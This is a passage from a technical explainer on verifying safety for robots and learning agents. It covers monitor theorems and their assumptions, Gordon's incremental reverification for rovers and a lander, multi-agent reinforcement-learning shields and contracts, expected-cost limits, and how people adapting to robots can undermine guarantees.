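For minimal intervention, Rashid numbers the interventions from 0 for continuing to 3 for an emergency stop. The theorem states that no permitted intervention has a lower number than the chosen one. There are infinitely many possible readings, but each leads to one of four risk levels, so a reader can confirm the result by checking that the monitor picks the leftmost "Yes" in each row of the table. The proof's main benefit is that it applies to the program that would run, so a programmer can't introduce an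 error by copying the table into other software.

"Minimal" refers only to this ranking. If the arm is pressing someone's hand against the bench, a protective stop may be worse than continuing. Moving the arm away would help, but it isn't one of the four interventions, so no theorem about the monitor can show that it's the better choice.

The proof also doesn't cover the accuracy of the sensor readings. If the technician is 30 centimeters away but a dirty sensor reports 2 meters, the monitor classifies the situation as safe and lets the arm continue. Every theorem still holds, because "safe" is the correct classification for the reported distance.

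The proof also doesn't cover the limits. Rashid intends the stopping distance to be smaller than the warning distance, but the theorems don't require this and would hold even if an engineer set both to zero. Someone has to work out a realistic stopping distance, for example with the industrial formula, before entering it.

Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations but has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors. The monitor assesses each reading independently, so a single clear reading would let the arm resume immediately after a stop. The theorems also do not establish that the arm's brakes engage when the monitor commands a stop.

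### From a model to a workplace

The methods answer different questions, and a good result from one can't replace a missing result from another:

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | No run of a finite model breaks the property, or the property has a certain probability | Whether the model omits something important |
| Theorem proving | The property follows from the definitions, even for infinitely many inputs | Whether the definitions fit the real robot and people |
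| Simulation | The control program worked in the runs that engineers tried | Other runs, and errors in the simulated physics or people |
| Field trials | The real robot and people succeeded under the conditions of the trial | Rare events, and situations too dangerous to test |

A proof shows that the team keeps the constraint if certain assumptions hold. In a workplace, they do not always hold. Suppose the proof for the arm at the workbench assumes that the technician's hand moves no faster than 2 meters per second, and that this is true in 99.9 percent of handovers. With 200 handovers a day, she exceeds the limit about once every five working days. The proof does not cover those handovers, though the arm may still avoid her by luck or because of a safety margin.

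Engineers can estimate how often an assumption fails by taking measurements at the bench. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one handover in a thousand breaks the speed limit, they would need about 3,000 handovers in a row without a violation, which would take 15 working days. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. A new technician may reach faster, and an arm that has learned to offer parts from a different angle may change how a technician reaches. After either change, the engineers would have to measure again.

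## Keeping guarantees when agents learn

A model check or proof covers only the behavior that engineers examined. An agent that keeps learning will later behave differently, and even a change that improves its work may allow a sequence of actions that they never checked. In a team, the change can also undermine guarantees about other agents, because engineers verified those agents' plans assuming that this one would act as before.

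Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) answered Weld and Etzioni's call to arms for such agents. She wanted an agent to confirm after every change that it still satisfied the constraints its users had set, and to do so quickly enough to keep working.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's example is a team on another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander receives samples and data, transmits to Earth, or pauses. Each machine has a finite-state plan, which consists of a few states, the actions allowed in each, and transitions that depend on what the machine and its teammates have just done. The team has to satisfy two properties:

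- The intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

The first is an *invariance* property, which forbids a combination of actions at every moment. The second is a *response* property, which requires one event to follow another and is a liveness property in Lamport's sense. A model checker confirmed that the three original plans together satisfy both.

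Suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Every sequence of actions the team can still perform was possible before the change, and the checker had found no violation in any of them. Both properties therefore still hold, and nobody needs to run the checker again.

A different change breaks both properties. In the original plan, if the lander transmits while the intermediary is receiving, the lander moves to its receiving state. Gordon points out that if the lander instead learns to stay in its transmitting state, the team can now reach a joint state in which both rovers are delivering and the lander is still in that state. The intermediary's only action there is to deliver and the lander may transmit, so the team can violate the first property. If the lander keeps transmitting, the intermediary can never hand anything over and the lander never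 receives, which violates the second. The lander has gained no new action, so an engineer who checked only the lander's plan would find nothing wrong.

### Changes that need no new check

Gordon proved which kinds of change are always safe, provided that the plan satisfied the property beforehand:

| Change to a plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition, or remove an action | Preserved | Preserved |
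| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Preserved if the whole team uses one joint plan | Not guaranteed |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Deletions and narrower conditions are safe because they only remove sequences of actions. Moving a condition within one joint plan makes no new joint action possible, so it can't introduce a forbidden one. But it can create a loop in which the team never produces the required response. If each agent has its own plan, even the guarantee for invariance properties no longer holds, as the lander's change shows.

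The result for deletions does not guarantee that the new plan is useful. A plan that allows no sequence of actions satisfies every property, because no sequence remains that could violate one. Gordon notes that the agent must separately check that its new plan isn't useless.

### Checking only what changed

For the other changes, Gordon developed *incremental reverification*, which repeats only the part of the check that a change could affect. In her larger experiments, three agents had plans with 45 states each and chose among 12 joint actions, so the joint plan had 45³ × 12 entries, or about 1.1 million. If one agent changes its response to one joint action in one state, only 45² = 2,025 entries can change. The program updates these entries, then searches for violations only from them onward.

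The fastest method, which requires no search, applies when the team uses one joint plan and learning widens the condition on an existing transition, so that a new action leads to the same next state as an old one. For a response property, the program rejects the change if the new action would require a response, or if the old action was the required response and the new one isn't. For example, if the lander could previously make a transition only by receiving, the program won't let it make the same transition by pausing, since some sequence may have relied on that reception.

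This method took about 6 microseconds, while a full check took 2,871 seconds, or 48 minutes. Gordon's reported speedup of half a billion times comes from comparing these two figures, which are averages over 30 runs on randomly generated plans, with five response properties.

The comparison overstates the fast method's advantage. The full check recorded an average of 12,553 errors per run and ran a further search for each one, whereas the fast method only accepted or rejected the change. When Gordon tested a more general kind of change that happened to cause no errors, the full check for response properties took 0.77 seconds and the best incremental method took 0.09, a speedup of only about eightfold.

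Half of the fast method's predictions for the 45-state plans were also false alarms. It never approves harmful changes to a previously correct plan, but it often rejects harmless ones. Gordon argued that this matters little, because an agent can try many other changes in the time a full check takes. Her methods don't cover probabilities or deadlines, and assume that agents take turns learning and make one change at a time.

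### Shields during training

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a decision policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. It may adjust thousands of numbers in a neural network at once, so there is no single table entry to recheck. It also has to try actions before learning which are harmful. A shield avoids both problems by restricting the agent's actions whatever its current policy.

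*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea from one agent to several. Its *centralized* shield checks the team's joint action. To build it, engineers supply a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the surroundings. A program combines the two and removes every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly removes states from which no joint action is sure to keep the team among the remaining states. When no such states are left, the team can stay safe indefinitely from any remaining state.

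During training, the shield allows a joint action if it leads to one of these states. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and the agents whose choices it changed receive a penalty. For example, two agents stand next to each other in a corridor, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. If orange tries to move left while blue stays, the shield makes orange stay too. If both try to move left, the shield allows it.

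The guarantee holds as long as the rough model captures everything relevant to the rule. But the work of building the shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their *factored* shields divide the space instead. One shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6, and each monitors only the agents in its own area. An agent can cross the border only if both shields approve. Otherwise it stays where it is. The shield for the area it is leaving must keep other agents out of its cell until it has left.

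In post-training tests with two agents on four maps, a learning algorithm averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions without a shield and had none with either kind of shield. When four agents had to cross to opposite sides, they collided 14,419 times during 20,000 training episodes without a shield and never with factored shields. The unshielded agents earned more reward, so a team may score well even when its members collide often.

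A larger penalty for collisions did not solve the problem. With a simpler learning algorithm, some collisions remained however high the penalty, and on two of the maps the agents stopped trying to reach their destinations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a single agent near lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

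### Promises between agents

In the corridor, orange can safely move left only if blue does too. A central shield can allow both to move left, but a shield that controls only orange has to forbid the move unless it can rely on blue. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is dangerous. If each shield has to account for anything the other agent might do, both must forbid 1. The team then loses the safe combination (1, 0), even if it gives the highest reward.

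Their solution is a *contract* with one promise for each agent. If the second agent's shield always holds it to 0, the first agent's shield can permit 1. A program certifies the whole contract before training starts. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule and that every agent always has at least one permitted action. It also checks that any combination of permitted actions leads to a state where this is still true.

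*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes an earlier method that works when dependencies run in one direction, as in a line of cars where each relies only on those ahead. Contracts allow agents to rely on each other, because the program checks all the promises at once. This check rules out unsafe circular arguments, but the agents can still deadlock because "wait" may be a permitted action.

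During training, the system tries different certified contracts and favors those that yield the most reward, switching only between episodes. In one of six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If each agent has its own ordinary shield, the runner is kept away from the doors because either holder might leave. A contract that requires the holders to stay lets the runner go through.

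Separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule in three of the six environments. In the other three, contracts improved the team's reward. But the tests involved only two or three learning agents, and the certification relies on a simplified, finite model of each environment. Each agent must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports collision-free results for agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

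Contracts would be risky if a person took one of the roles. A shield can keep a robot standing on a pressure plate that holds a door open, but a person may step off to answer the phone. If the runner's shield depends on the person staying there, the runner may be trapped behind the closed door.

Most shields also assume that engineers already know the safety-relevant ways the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is seldom true. Its method estimates the probabilities of these responses from samples and builds a shield for the worst case consistent with the estimates. The agent is then safe with high confidence rather than certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate.

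### Limits on average harm

Many learning methods give each unsafe event a cost and require the *expected* cost of an episode to stay below a limit, rather than blocking individual actions. A common technique subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as impact penalties do, but raises the weight whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose a robot arm must keep its average harm score at or below 1 per shift, where a light brush against the technician's hand scores 1 and a crushed finger scores 100. Consider two decision policies:

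| | What happens | Average score | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | One light brush in every shift | 1 | 1 |
| Second policy | No contact in 99 shifts out of 100, a crushed finger in the other | 1 | 100 |

Both policies keep the average within the limit, but over a year of 250 shifts, the second would crush two or three fingers. A hard constraint that no shift may score above 1 rules out the second policy and still allows the first.

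A limit of zero on the expected cost would exclude both policies in theory, because the average number of harmful events can be zero only if they never happen. In practice, the learning algorithm approaches the limit gradually, and it learns which actions are harmful by letting the agent take them. Guo and colleagues add that such methods can be unstable, slow to converge and sensitive to their settings. In their own system, only the planner learns, while the safety controller beneath it stays fixed, so learning can't weaken the safety theorem. They trained the planner with three agents and used it with up to 21, and safety rates remained almost perfect.

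A constraint that allows no risk can block every useful action, as with a robot arm near a person. The shields in the lava experiment instead used risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and a small number of violations remained. Engineers need to know whether such a threshold covers a whole task or a single step, because small risks add up over many steps.

### People who adapt to the agents

A shield can keep an agent's behavior within limits while the agent learns, but the person working beside it learns too. A technician who has seen a robot arm stop for her many times may start reaching across it faster, or stop looking at it first. The assumptions about her movements may then no longer be true, even though the arm's software has not changed.

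There is some evidence that fixed models of people stop working as people adapt. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes online and in-person studies of methods robots use to influence people's behavior. These methods assume that a person always responds to the same robot behavior in the same way, and they worked for a handful of interactions but failed as people adapted.

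Familiarity doesn't necessarily make people bolder. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, 2025) reports that participants who played the casualty in a simulated rescue felt less safe after repeated exposure to the robot. A technician who feels this way might pull back suddenly, which could also invalidate a prediction of where her hand will go.

These studies measured influence and feelings of safety, but not whether people's adaptation caused a verified safety constraint to fail, and direct evidence on that appears to be lacking. Studies of mutual adaptation are also often small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, includes studies with only 12 and 22 participants.

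Changes in people's habits probably threaten guarantees calibrated on recorded movements, such as that of Thumm and colleagues, more than guarantees that assume only a maximum speed.

Adaptation is also gradual, so there is no single event after which engineers would know to measure again. They could instead keep a running count of violations of the assumption. If the technician's hand normally exceeds the assumed speed about once every five working days, they should expect about four violations in 20 working days. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to slow the arm until they have measured her movements again.
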